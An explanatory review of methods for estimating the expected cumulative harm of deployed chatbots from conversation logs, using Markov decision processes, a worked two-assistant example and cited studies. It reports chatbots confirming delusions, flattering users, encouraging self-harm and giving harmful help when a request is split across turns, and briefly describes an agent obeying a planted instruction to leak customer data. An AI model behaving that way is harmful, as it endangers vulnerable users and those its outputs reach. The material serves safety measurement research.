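# Measuring the cumulative harm of deployed conversational AI from interaction logs

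## Conversations, logs and how harm can build up over turns

Companies that run conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually keep the text of users' conversations. These stored records, called interaction logs, contain what people actually typed and what the assistant answered, so they can be used to estimate how much harm an assistant does in ordinary use. This harm ranges from dangerous instructions to flattery that feeds a delusion. Anybody would recognise some of it in a single reply, but some builds up over many replies, none of which looks bad alone. This is the main reason for measuring whole conversations.

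### What a log contains and what it leaves out

A turn is one user message together with the assistant's reply. A conversation is a series of turns in one thread, where the assistant receives the earlier messages again with each new one. A session is an unbroken stretch of use, which may include several conversations, and a user may return to the same conversation over many sessions. A single user may hold hundreds of conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) sampled 11,905 users from the 2024 logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, deliberately including many heavy users. They exchanged 4,879,568 messages in 812,650 conversations, or about six messages per conversation and 68 conversations per user. Conversation lengths vary widely. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported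 psychological harm from chatbots. Their median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the mean works out to 82 because some conversations ran very long.

Besides the text, a log may hold the time of each message, some link between conversations and accounts, and the version of the model, but the quality of these fields varies between logs. The server behind WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, stored single turns, and its makers joined 2.7 million of them into conversations by matching the earlier text, the IP address and the browser's request headers (*WildChat*, 2024). A later release gives the time of each reply to the second, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), but identifies users only by a hashed (scrambled) IP address, which several people may share. Hicke and Tomlinson could track Copilot users by logins and cookies, but in WildChat they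 had to discard some 677,000 conversations, mostly to exclude shared networks, before they could treat each address as one user.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) relied on two other WildChat fields, the exact model version and the sampling settings, which control how random the replies are. Another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, includes neither the sampling settings nor a user identifier. Moore and colleagues could not determine which model had written the replies to nine of their 19 participants.

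Logs of this kind do not record what the user did after the last message. A person who asked about a medicine may have taken it, thrown it away or phoned a pharmacist, and the log would be the same in each case.

### The model and the assistant

A language model is the trained network that produces text. The assistant a user talks to is that model together with its hidden instructions, filters, memory and tools. Researchers mostly test bare models through an API, a programming interface that leaves out many of these components, and their results do not reliably carry over to the assistant. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven chat products and to the matching models. On average, the models were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the products. Adding publicly circulated copies of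 the hidden instructions, or changing the sampling settings, did not reliably close the gap.

The gap between the API and the app can be far larger for harmful behaviour, and either one can do worse. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Human graders found nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as sycophancy and reinforcement of delusions, from ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT app. With ChatGPT-5, the app did somewhat worse than the API. The same API endpoint also reversed its behaviour completely within two months. Identifying what produced a log therefore requires the date and version as well as the product's name.

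*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) generalizes this point, arguing that tests of a model remain valid evidence about the model but do not by themselves show how a system built around it will behave in a particular workflow and under particular oversight. Logs of the deployed product have an advantage here because the replies they contain already reflect every layer of the system.

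### A conversation as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice, and it fits a conversation fairly well. Suppose a student asks an assistant to tidy up an email requesting more time for an essay, and the assistant does. The student then asks how much coffee is safe in one night, and the assistant gives a figure. Next, the student mentions two nights without sleep and asks for a plan to get through a third.

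The *state* at this point is the conversation so far and the student's situation, including the deadline, the tiredness, and whether anyone else is at home. The *action* is the assistant's reply, which might be the plan, the plan with advice to sleep first, or a refusal. The *transition* is the move to a new state, in which the student writes another message or leaves. The probability of each transition depends on the reply. For about half of the models that allowed a precise measurement, Kireyev estimated that a refusal lowers the chance of the user writing again by 3 to 17 percentage points.

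The *reward* is a number attached to each step. Here it is the negative of the turn's harm score, so a harmless reply has a reward of 0 and a reply with a harm score of 2 has a reward of −2. The *policy* is the rule for picking a reply in each state, which here is the assistant itself. The rule is usually random because language models sample their words, so the same model can refuse a request one time and grant it another.

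"Markov" means that, given the current state and the reply, earlier events add nothing to a prediction of the next state. This is always true of the conversation text, since the state already includes the whole conversation. Applying it to the student's situation means assuming that the state includes everything about the student that matters. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) draw much the same analogy and concede that language models are not exactly Markovian. Their state is the conversation text alone, and their reward is whatever shapes the model's behaviour in training, such as a user's thumbs up. Measuring harm requires a different reward, which a human or machine judge assigns afterwards, whatever the developer trained the system to do.

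Unlike a simple count of bad replies, the MDP accounts for both the harm in each reply and the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. A plan for a third night awake may be only mildly harmful as a text, but the student may also return the next evening after following it, in a worse condition and with a request that has no good answer. Expected cumulative harm, which is the sum of the harm scores in a conversation averaged over conversations, is meant to capture both effects.

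### What nobody can see in the text

The student's exhaustion is part of the state, but neither the assistant nor a later reader of the log observes it beyond what the student mentions. Mathematicians call such a process partially observable. The assistant may have even less information than the reader because, as Gilbert and colleagues point out, a model processes only the part of a conversation that fits in its context window.

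Conversation logs leave out information that psychiatrists consider important. In their viewpoint *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (JMIR Mental Health, April 2026), Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a person's mental state cannot be reliably judged from a transcript. Two users may write similar sentences while one is calm and the other highly agitated. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and some patients whose talk is wildly disordered are no danger to anyone.

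Estimates from logs treat two conversations with identical text as the same state, although the same reply may calm one user and harm the other. The estimated transitions are therefore averages over people whose differences the logs don't show. Even a simple event, such as the user writing again, is ambiguous. For one model, Kireyev found an apparent rise in further messages after refusals, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and traced it to persistent users who were retrying the refused request. It would have been wrong to interpret those messages as a sign of satisfaction.

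### Why tests of single replies can miss harm

Most safety tests send a model one prompt and grade one reply. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests overlook "interaction harms", which are gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated exchanges. It gives the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes the usual tests, but the student's decisions and emotional dependence gradually shift.

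Harm can build up in several ways. Small effects can compound, as when slightly biased answers shape a long series of hiring decisions. Warmth that is harmless in one exchange can produce an unhealthy attachment when sustained. Some behaviour, such as a model claiming to have human desires, may not appear until several turns have passed.

Morrin and colleagues reach a similar view from clinical experience. They describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and they note that harm such as lost sleep or withdrawal from other people can develop without any overtly unsafe text. Newer tests tend to use about five turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Morrin and colleagues want the whole dialogue to be the unit of evaluation. Their evidence includes an OpenAI test in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable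 replies less often as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was steadier.

Both papers present arguments rather than measurements, so they establish that harm can build up over a conversation but not how often it does. Both teams also object to relying on logs alone. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that finding manipulative language in a reply does not prove that it influenced anyone, and Morrin and colleagues want transcripts linked to health records and users' own reports. A harm score computed from text is therefore at best a proxy for what happened to the user.

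There is also some evidence that single-reply tests do better than these arguments suggest, at least for ranking models. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) graded models on socially harmful behaviour, such as flattery and pretending to be human, first on replies to opening messages and then on replies throughout 229 real conversations of two to five turns. Across the 15 models graded both ways, the two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order). But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 were large exceptions, falling from fifth and sixth on opening messages to 11th and 14th over the conversations. These conversations were also far shorter than the ones that worry the psychiatrists.

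### Three patterns of harm

It helps to separate three patterns, because they call for different ways of reading a log.

Harm can come from a single bad reply, in which case the length of the conversation matters only because every turn is another chance for one. *TRACE* (2026) gives an upper bound: the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. A lower bound requires assuming that the risk persists. If each turn carries a chance of at least *p* of an unsafe reply, given that none has occurred so far, then the chance over *T* turns is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, this lower bound is 18% for 20 turns and 63% for 100. Unsafe replies can be very rare and still account for most of the total harm. Among the 391,562 messages that Moore and colleagues examined, 69 expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts, and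 the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of these cases.

**Gradual drift.** The user and assistant may also influence each other gradually, until they say things that would have been unthinkable at the start. In the same logs, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so, and conversations went on more than twice as long after messages of this kind. These are correlations among 19 people who had all come to harm, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Romantic talk may prolong a conversation, or people already absorbed in one may turn romantic. Averages can hide drift. Kirgis and colleagues found that, over whole conversations in the app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often but at different times. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth of 20 turns, long before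 a spiral would have fully developed.

Sometimes messages are alarming only in combination. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) isolated this effect with a scripted 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks. The user lets slip five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as an apology for being slow after bad sleep. The five signs appear together in the last message in one version, and one at a time, every fifth turn, in the other. Mental health support workers decided what an adequate final reply would be, and their standard hardly differed between the versions.

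The models' replies varied widely. GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together and in 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3 fell from 41% to 3%, while Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%. Peart and colleagues used the API without a system prompt, so the figures describe the models, not deployed assistants. Still, the design shows how a judge reading a log turn by turn could be misled, because they would see a sensible answer about dinner and one mild remark about sleep, and find nothing to score.

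Users with bad intentions can exploit the same weakness. In simulated conversations, *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared a harmful aim stated in one request with the same aim split over several turns. All three models tested, including models that had looked robust to the single request, gave much more harmful help when the aim was split.

### Which assistant, harm to whom, and per what unit

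An analyst comparing the logs of several assistants needs to determine which one does more harm, to whom, and per what unit. The people harmed may include people other than the users. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish users who set out to hurt others, users who are themselves harmed, and users who hurt others unintentionally, for example by trusting a biased judgement about a job applicant. Users also face different levels of risk. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety in real use depends on who is using a system and for what purpose, which isolated prompts leave out. The assistant that is safest on average could still be the most harmful to people in a mental health crisis.

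The choice of unit alone can change which assistant ranks as safer. If one reply in 100 from assistant A is harmful and one in 200 from assistant B, B looks twice as safe per reply. But if A's conversations average four replies and B's average 20, A produces four harmful replies per 100 conversations and B produces ten. The ranking reverses again if A's users hold five conversations a week and B's users hold only one. In a week, 100 users of A then receive 20 harmful replies, and 100 users of B receive ten.

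## Expected cumulative harm as a measure

As a formula, the expected cumulative harm of an assistant is:

*H*(π) = E[ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> *h*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) ]

Here π is the assistant's policy, and *t* numbers the turns, starting from 0. The state at turn *t* is *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, the assistant's reply is *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, and *h*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the harm score of that reply in that state. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later turns less weight. Σ sums over the turns until the conversation ends. E is the average over the randomness in who arrives and with what opening message, which reply the assistant samples, how the user responds, and when the user leaves.

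A conversation with harm scores of 0, 0, 2 and 1 has a total of 3 if γ is 1. If γ is 0.5, the four turns have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the total is 0.625.

The harm score depends on the state as well as the reply because the same action can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work inside companies, gives the example of an agent summarising customer feedback for a product team. The agent also extracts customers' identifiers from internal notes and accepts a planted instruction to share the summary externally. Its last step, sending the summary to the requested address, would look ordinary on its own.

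### The recursive form

To calculate *H*(π) from a model of the conversation, it helps to write *V*(*s*) for the harm to expect from state *s* until the end. The sum splits into the present turn and everything after it:

*h*<sub>0</sub> + γ*h*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*h*<sub>2</sub> + … = *h*<sub>0</sub> + γ(*h*<sub>1</sub> + γ*h*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The part in brackets is the same kind of sum, started one turn later. Under the Markov assumption its average depends only on the next state, *s*′, so it equals *V*(*s*′). Averaging over the replies the assistant might give, and over the states that might follow, produces the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

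*V*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a*|*s*) [ *h*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) ]

The assistant gives reply *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a*|*s*), and state *s*′ comes next with probability *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*). *V* is 0 after the conversation has ended. Each state has one such equation, and *H*(π) is the average of *V* over the states in which conversations begin.

The expression in square brackets is *Q*(*s*, *a*) in textbook notation, the harm to expect if the assistant gives reply *a* now and then carries on as usual. Two replies can have the same *h* but a different *Q*. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two replies that a safety classifier rates as equally harmless. One is riskier because the conversation may drift from vapes to drugs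 a few turns later.

### From training dialogue systems to measuring harm

Dialogue researchers used this mathematics in the 1990s, with rewards in place of harm. In *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (1998) treated the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem. They wanted a computer to find the best strategy, but they also listed objective evaluation as an advantage of the approach.

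Soon afterwards, in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Singh, Kearns and colleagues applied it to records of two voice systems, with 146 dialogues from TOOT, which gave train times, and 227 from ELVIS, which read out email. They treated the population of users as the environment and, in principle, the whole dialogue so far as the state. The only reward came from a survey at the end. For TOOT, it was +1 if the user would use the system again, 0 for "maybe" and −1 for "no". The team then used software to estimate the value of different states and found, for example, that it fell as signs of trouble such as silences and requests for help accumulated. Later researchers treated the state as partly hidden, to allow for errors in the system's understanding of the user, as Mnasri (2019) recounts in *Recent advances in conversational NLP*.

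Work on language models has revived the idea. SCOPE, a method from Chen and colleagues, looks ahead from each candidate reply and picks the one with the highest expected total reward. In one test, the reward was the negative of a harm score from Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier. Another model played the user for five turns from each of 100 opening messages. With about three seconds of planning per turn, SCOPE produced less harmful conversations than a method that picked the reply with the best immediate score. So a reply's later harm can differ enough from its immediate harm to matter, at least with a simulated user. When the reward was instead the length of the user's messages, the simulated users wrote about 150 tokens (word fragments) more.

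*Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a similar scheme for an assistant that suggests messages to a business chatting with a customer. The reward is 1 if the customer buys something or does something else the business wanted. Jiang and colleagues propose estimating *Q* by adding up the discounted reward that followed each logged suggestion and fitting a model to predict that sum. With harm scores as the reward, the same procedure would predict the harm that follows a given reply. Jiang and colleagues use their estimate of *Q* only to train a better assistant.

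Training is meant to find the best policy, so the recursion in Chen and colleagues' paper takes the maximum over possible replies. A measure of harm must instead describe the assistant as it is, by weighting each reply by how often the assistant gives it.

Training also doesn't require different systems to use the same reward scale. The ELVIS reward was a satisfaction score between 8 and 40, whereas TOOT's ranged from −1 to +1. Each reward was good enough to improve its own system, but nobody could have ranked the two systems by comparing their totals.

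Designers of dialogue systems have also often treated length as a good sign. In *Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content*, Yu, Black and Rudnicky (2017) rewarded their film-promoting chatbot for longer conversations, assuming that people stay with a system they like. In a measure of cumulative harm, extra turns can only increase the total or leave it unchanged.

An analyst who has an assistant's complete logs can estimate *H*(π) directly by averaging the conversation totals, without a model of transitions. The recursion becomes useful when conversations break off early, when the logs come from a different assistant, or when the analyst wants to know why a total is high.

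### A worked example with two assistants

Suppose a conversation is always in one of two states, ordinary or escalated. "Escalated" might mean that the assistant is reinforcing a user's delusion. Every conversation starts in the ordinary state. Each escalated turn counts as one unit of harm, and each ordinary turn as zero.

With assistant A, the conversation ends after any turn with probability 0.20. After an ordinary turn, it continues to another ordinary turn with probability 0.78 and to an escalated turn with probability 0.02. After an escalated turn, it continues to an ordinary turn with probability 0.50 and to another escalated turn with probability 0.30.

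Assistant B is half as likely as Assistant A to escalate. At each turn, its ordinary conversations escalate with probability 0.01, stay ordinary with probability 0.79, and end with probability 0.20. But its escalated conversations tend to stay escalated. At each turn, they return to ordinary with probability 0.05, stay escalated with probability 0.90, and end with probability 0.05.

Write *V*<sub>O</sub> and *V*<sub>E</sub> for the expected harm from the ordinary and the escalated state. With γ at 1, the Bellman equations for A are:

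*V*<sub>O</sub> = 0.78*V*<sub>O</sub> + 0.02*V*<sub>E</sub>
*V*<sub>E</sub> = 1 + 0.50*V*<sub>O</sub> + 0.30*V*<sub>E</sub>

The top line gives *V*<sub>O</sub> = (0.02/0.22)*V*<sub>E</sub>, or 0.091*V*<sub>E</sub>. Substituting this into the bottom line gives *V*<sub>E</sub> = 1.53, so *V*<sub>O</sub> = 0.14. For B, the same steps give *V*<sub>O</sub> = (0.01/0.21)*V*<sub>E</sub>, or 0.048*V*<sub>E</sub>, and then *V*<sub>E</sub> = 10.24 and *V*<sub>O</sub> = 0.49.

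The factors 0.091 and 0.048 are the probabilities that a conversation ever escalates with A and B, respectively. Expected harm is this probability multiplied by the expected number of escalated turns from the first one onwards, which is about 1.5 for A and 10 for B. In 1,000 conversations, A has 91 that escalate, with 139 escalated turns in total, while B has 48, with 488 escalated turns. The average conversation length is similar for both, at 5.0 turns with A and 5.4 with B, so it barely reflects this difference.

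| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that ever escalate | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Expected harm, whole conversation, γ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Expected harm, first six turns, γ = 1 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| Expected harm, first five turns, γ = 1 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Expected harm, whole conversation, γ = 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.165 |
| Expected harm, whole conversation, γ = 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

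### Discounting and the horizon

With γ at 0.5, B ranks as safer, although neither assistant has changed. The order switches at a γ of about 0.66. Anyone who ranks assistants by discounted harm therefore needs a reason for the γ they choose.

The usual reasons for discounting apply poorly to conversations. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a process that could run forever, but conversations end. Yu and colleagues mention that γ can also be read as the chance of surviving each step. But logs already show when conversations end, and the transition probabilities in the example already include the chance of ending. Setting γ to 0.5 would be like adding a 50% chance, after every turn, of discarding the rest of the conversation. This would remove most of B's harm, which comes in long unbroken runs.

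There is also no moral reason to care less about harm in the fortieth turn than in the second, when the two may be only an hour apart. Discounting does make an estimate less noisy, because a few very long conversations no longer dominate it, but it does this by giving less weight to the people harmed late in those conversations. Even a mild discount has a large effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, the 300th turn has about 5% of the weight of the first.

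The natural choice for harm is therefore γ = 1, with an explicit horizon if the analyst has to stop counting somewhere. The horizon can change the ranking just as γ can. In the example, B looks slightly safer than A over the first five turns but slightly worse over the first six, and after 20 turns B's total is 0.37 and A's is 0.14. Chen and colleagues simulated five-turn conversations and found that looking more than about four turns ahead brought SCOPE little further benefit, but conversations that short could hardly have shown otherwise.

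The early turns of a conversation can understate its harm. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared a normal model with models deliberately made harmful, in 116 conversations of 20 turns each. The harmful models' safety scores dropped significantly after the second turn. The normal model's scores stayed high throughout, so length alone did not cause the decline.

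The horizon may also need to extend beyond one conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides of users who had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months, but notes that the reports do not establish causation. If such a user opens a new thread every evening, a sum over single conversations restarts from zero each time. An analyst with reliable user identifiers could instead apply the same formula to each user's conversations over a month, treating them as one long process.

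### The argument for the measure

The case for ranking assistants by *H*(π) rests on five premises:

- The harms of separate turns add up to the harm of the conversation.
- All harms fit on one scale.
- The average total is the right thing to compare.
- The assistants face the same population of users.
- The state contains whatever governs the rest of the conversation.

If all five assumptions are true, the assistant with the lower *H*(π) does less harm in the same number of conversations. Each assumption needs to be checked.

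### Whether harms add up

Some harms don't simply add up. An assistant that gives the same dangerous instructions twice has probably not done twice the damage, and several mild replies may together cause harm that none of them would cause alone.

Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) ran into this second problem in a simulation described in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*. They trained a model to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, with adjustable weights on the two. They used another model to simulate users of different types, such as a child or an expert, and generate follow-up questions for five turns. The simulated user rated each reply, and at the end they used a separate model to judge whether that type of user would be satisfied with the whole conversation.

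Optimising each reply separately could make the whole conversation worse. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to replies that were acceptable individually but had a harmful effect over the five turns. Choosing the balance for each type of user based on the final verdicts gave the best results. The experiment shows that good scores for single replies need not produce a good conversation, but it is weaker evidence about harm because the final verdict was a yes or no on satisfaction, and models played both the users and the judge.

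Evidence from mental health conversations is more favourable to adding up harm across exchanges. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) scored each exchange without its context and also scored the full conversations, using the same criteria. The average of the exchange scores closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. This does not show that harm adds up, because a conversation of 40 equally bad exchanges has the same average as one of four. Scoring exchanges without context also means the study cannot show how earlier messages change the harm in a later one.

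The best reply to the objection is to score each turn by the harm it *adds*, given everything before it. Repeating the dangerous instructions then scores close to zero, and a mild reply that completes a harmful pattern scores high. When γ = 1, this scoring makes the premise true by construction. If *G*<sub>*t*</sub> is the harm of the whole conversation up to turn *t*, each turn's score is *G*<sub>*t*</sub> − *G*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, and the scores sum to the final harm minus the initial harm because the intermediate terms cancel. Any measure of a whole conversation's harm can therefore be written as a sum over turns, provided that the state includes the full history.

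In SCOPE, Chen and colleagues define a turn's reward as the change in the score of the entire conversation. A drawback of this method is that a later turn can cancel earlier harm. If the whole-conversation harm score rises from 0 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.3, the turns contribute +0.8 and −0.5, and the total is 0.3. That is reasonable if the assistant corrected a wrong dose before the user took it, but not if the conversation only changed topic. The judge has to read the whole conversation up to that point to tell these cases apart.

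Some cases where harms seem not to add are changes of state, which the MDP handles without special scoring. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a workshop paper, proposes that an agent's actions can move its surroundings into a risky state, which then makes further risky actions more likely. It defines both effects within an MDP and reports finding them in an experiment modelled on traffic monitoring. Assistant B has the same problem. Each of its escalated turns counts as one unit of harm, as with A, and all the extra harm comes from the 0.90 probability of staying escalated. Traffic monitoring differs greatly from chat, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in conversations.

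### One scale for all harms

Adding up harm across turns requires a common unit, so somebody must decide how many flattering replies are as bad as one that encourages self-harm. How a judge could assign such numbers consistently is a separate problem. For the sum to work, harmless turns must also score exactly zero.

Adding a constant to every score can change the ranking, even though doubling every score can't, because longer conversations accumulate more of the constant. Suppose a judge gives every harmless reply a score of 0.02 instead of 0. This adds 0.08 units of harm per conversation for an assistant whose conversations average four turns, and 0.40 for one whose conversations average 20. In the example, an error of that size could outweigh the real difference between A and B.

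A deeper objection is that some kinds of harm cannot be measured on a common scale. An analyst can do much of the comparison without one by calculating a separate expected total for each kind of harm. Because expectation is linear, *H*(π) is the weighted sum of these totals, so an assistant with a lower total than another for every kind of harm ranks as safer whatever the weights.

Otherwise, the analyst can report how bad one harm must be relative to another for the ranking of assistants to change. Suppose assistant C averages 0.30 flattering replies and 0.001 encouragements of self-harm per conversation, and D averages 0.10 and 0.002. D is safer only if one encouragement of self-harm is less bad than 200 flattering replies. Most people could judge whether it is, even if they could not put a number on either harm.

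### Whether the average is what matters

Multiplying the average harm per conversation by the number of conversations gives the total harm an assistant does, which a company or regulator would presumably want to reduce. The average also reflects both how often harm occurs and how long it lasts.

However, an average can be the same for an assistant that slightly annoys everyone and one that ruins a few lives. Some researchers prefer to limit the probability of a bad outcome. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, describe a user's relationship with a chatbot in five stages, from using it as a tool to replacing human relationships with it. They define risk as the probability of reaching a harmful stage and require the assistant to keep it below a set limit. If escalation counts as the harmful stage in the two-assistant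 example, this criterion favours B because fewer of its conversations ever escalate, but it doesn't distinguish one escalated turn from 30.

The average can in principle reflect severe outcomes if they are given very high harm scores, such as 10,000 units for a ruined life. But the estimate then depends on a handful of conversations and on a score that is hard to defend. Measures of the worst cases and of the share of conversations with any harm are therefore useful alongside the average.

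### Whether the users are the same

In the formula, only the policy π describes the assistant. The opening states and many of the transitions depend on the users, so two assistants with identical policies could have very different totals if one has more users in distress.

In the example, each of A's conversations that begins in the escalated state has an expected harm of 1.53 instead of 0.14. If just over a quarter of A's conversations began that way and none of B's did, A would have the same total as B. Transitions also vary between people. In Picano and Niyato's model, the same kind of reply pushes a more susceptible user further towards dependence.

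To compare two assistants with different users, we can fix a reference population and calculate each assistant's expected cumulative harm for it, for instance by giving more weight to the kinds of user underrepresented in one assistant's logs. This requires knowing who the users are, which often can't be determined from the logs. It also leaves out the harm an assistant causes by influencing who uses it, since a reputation for agreeing with everything may attract the people it harms most.

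### Whether the state contains enough

Jiang and colleagues include the whole history in the state, so the Markov assumption holds for the text of a conversation. But almost every long conversation is then a state that occurs only once, and nobody can estimate a transition probability from one case.

Analysts therefore have to summarise. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a method for predicting when AI agents will break safety rules, reduces an agent's history to three items: the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states, few enough to estimate. Each item records the worst point reached so far, so the state retains some information about the past but can never improve. That may suit an agent that has leaked a password, but a measure built this way would miss the difference between A and B, which is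 mostly in recovery.

Singh and colleagues warned that sparse data may leave some states with no usable estimate, and that values calculated from different summaries cannot be compared directly if the summaries violate the Markov assumption. A ranking of assistants should therefore at least use the same summary for all of them.

How much a crude state matters depends on how the recursion is used. If the logs are complete and γ is 1, filling in the recursion with the observed frequencies and average harm scores gives exactly the plain average of the conversation totals, however poorly the state summarizes the conversation. This is because arrivals in each state must equal departures, so the model reproduces the observed number of turns in each state.

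Errors arise when the model has to predict something outside the logs. Suppose half of all escalated episodes end with probability 0.5 at each turn and half with probability 0.1, but the summary cannot distinguish them. They last two and ten turns on average, and the pooled model correctly gives an average of six. If a record breaks off after ten escalated turns, with the episode still under way, the episode is almost certainly of the slow kind and will last another ten turns on average, but the pooled model predicts only six more. Adding the number of escalated turns so far to the state would largely correct this error.

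An analyst cannot fully determine the user's condition even from the full history. Picano and Niyato assign a probability to each of their five stages and update the probabilities after every message, using cues in the user's writing. An analyst could do the same with a log and average the expected harm over the possible stages. The probabilities would only be as accurate as the assumed link between cues and stages. Picano and Niyato tested their full system on simulated users, whose true stages they had set themselves.

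## Deciding what counts as harm and scoring it

The formula for expected cumulative harm uses a harm score, so somebody has to decide what the score measures. For large logs, a language model nearly always assigns the scores by following written instructions. The instructions must specify whose harm counts, whether the harm has to have happened, how finely to grade it, how much of a conversation to grade at once, and whether a needless refusal is also a harm. Any of these choices can change which of two assistants looks safer. The scoring model also makes mistakes, and when harm is rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

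### Whose harm, and whether it has to have happened

Which assistant looks safer can depend on whose harm the score counts. Suppose one assistant will write a message meant to frighten a user's former partner, while another refuses but tells users that their doubtful business plans are brilliant. The first looks safer if the score covers only harm to users, but including harm to other people could reverse the ranking.

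Studies often cover either harm to users or conversations with malicious users, but not both. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured harm to users of Claude and excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they did not want an assistant to empower such aims. The HarmAmp benchmark, from *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, scores harm only in conversations with simulated users who have malicious aims, so an assistant could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

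A judge can score the harm a reply could cause (potential harm) or only the harm that the log shows it did cause (realised harm). Realised harm appears in a log only if the user comes back and mentions it. Suppose two assistants give the same bad advice equally often, but one keeps each user's history in a single thread and the other starts a new thread every day. Users who come back on a later day to say they regret following the advice will do so in the same conversation only with the single-thread assistant. That assistant therefore scores worse on realised harm, although the two tie on potential harm. Potential harm allows a fairer comparison, but it counts many replies that users ignored.

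### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues scored potential harm in 1,499,397 conversations, a random sample of one week's consumer traffic on Claude.ai in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

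The team could seldom tell from a log what a user truly values, so it mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, an interaction's potential to disempower the user. To protect privacy, the team used Clio, a tool in which language models read the conversations and produce counts and summaries of groups of similar cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these for three kinds of disempowerment potential, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. One kind is reality distortion, for which failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harms in themselves: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority.

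The table combines the severe rates that Anthropic published in its own summary with the paper's rates of realised harm.

| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
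| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of traffic. This potential also rose with each amplifying factor. Reality distortion came mostly from flattering agreement and rarely from invented facts. It usually escalated over the conversation, while the other two kinds mostly stayed level.

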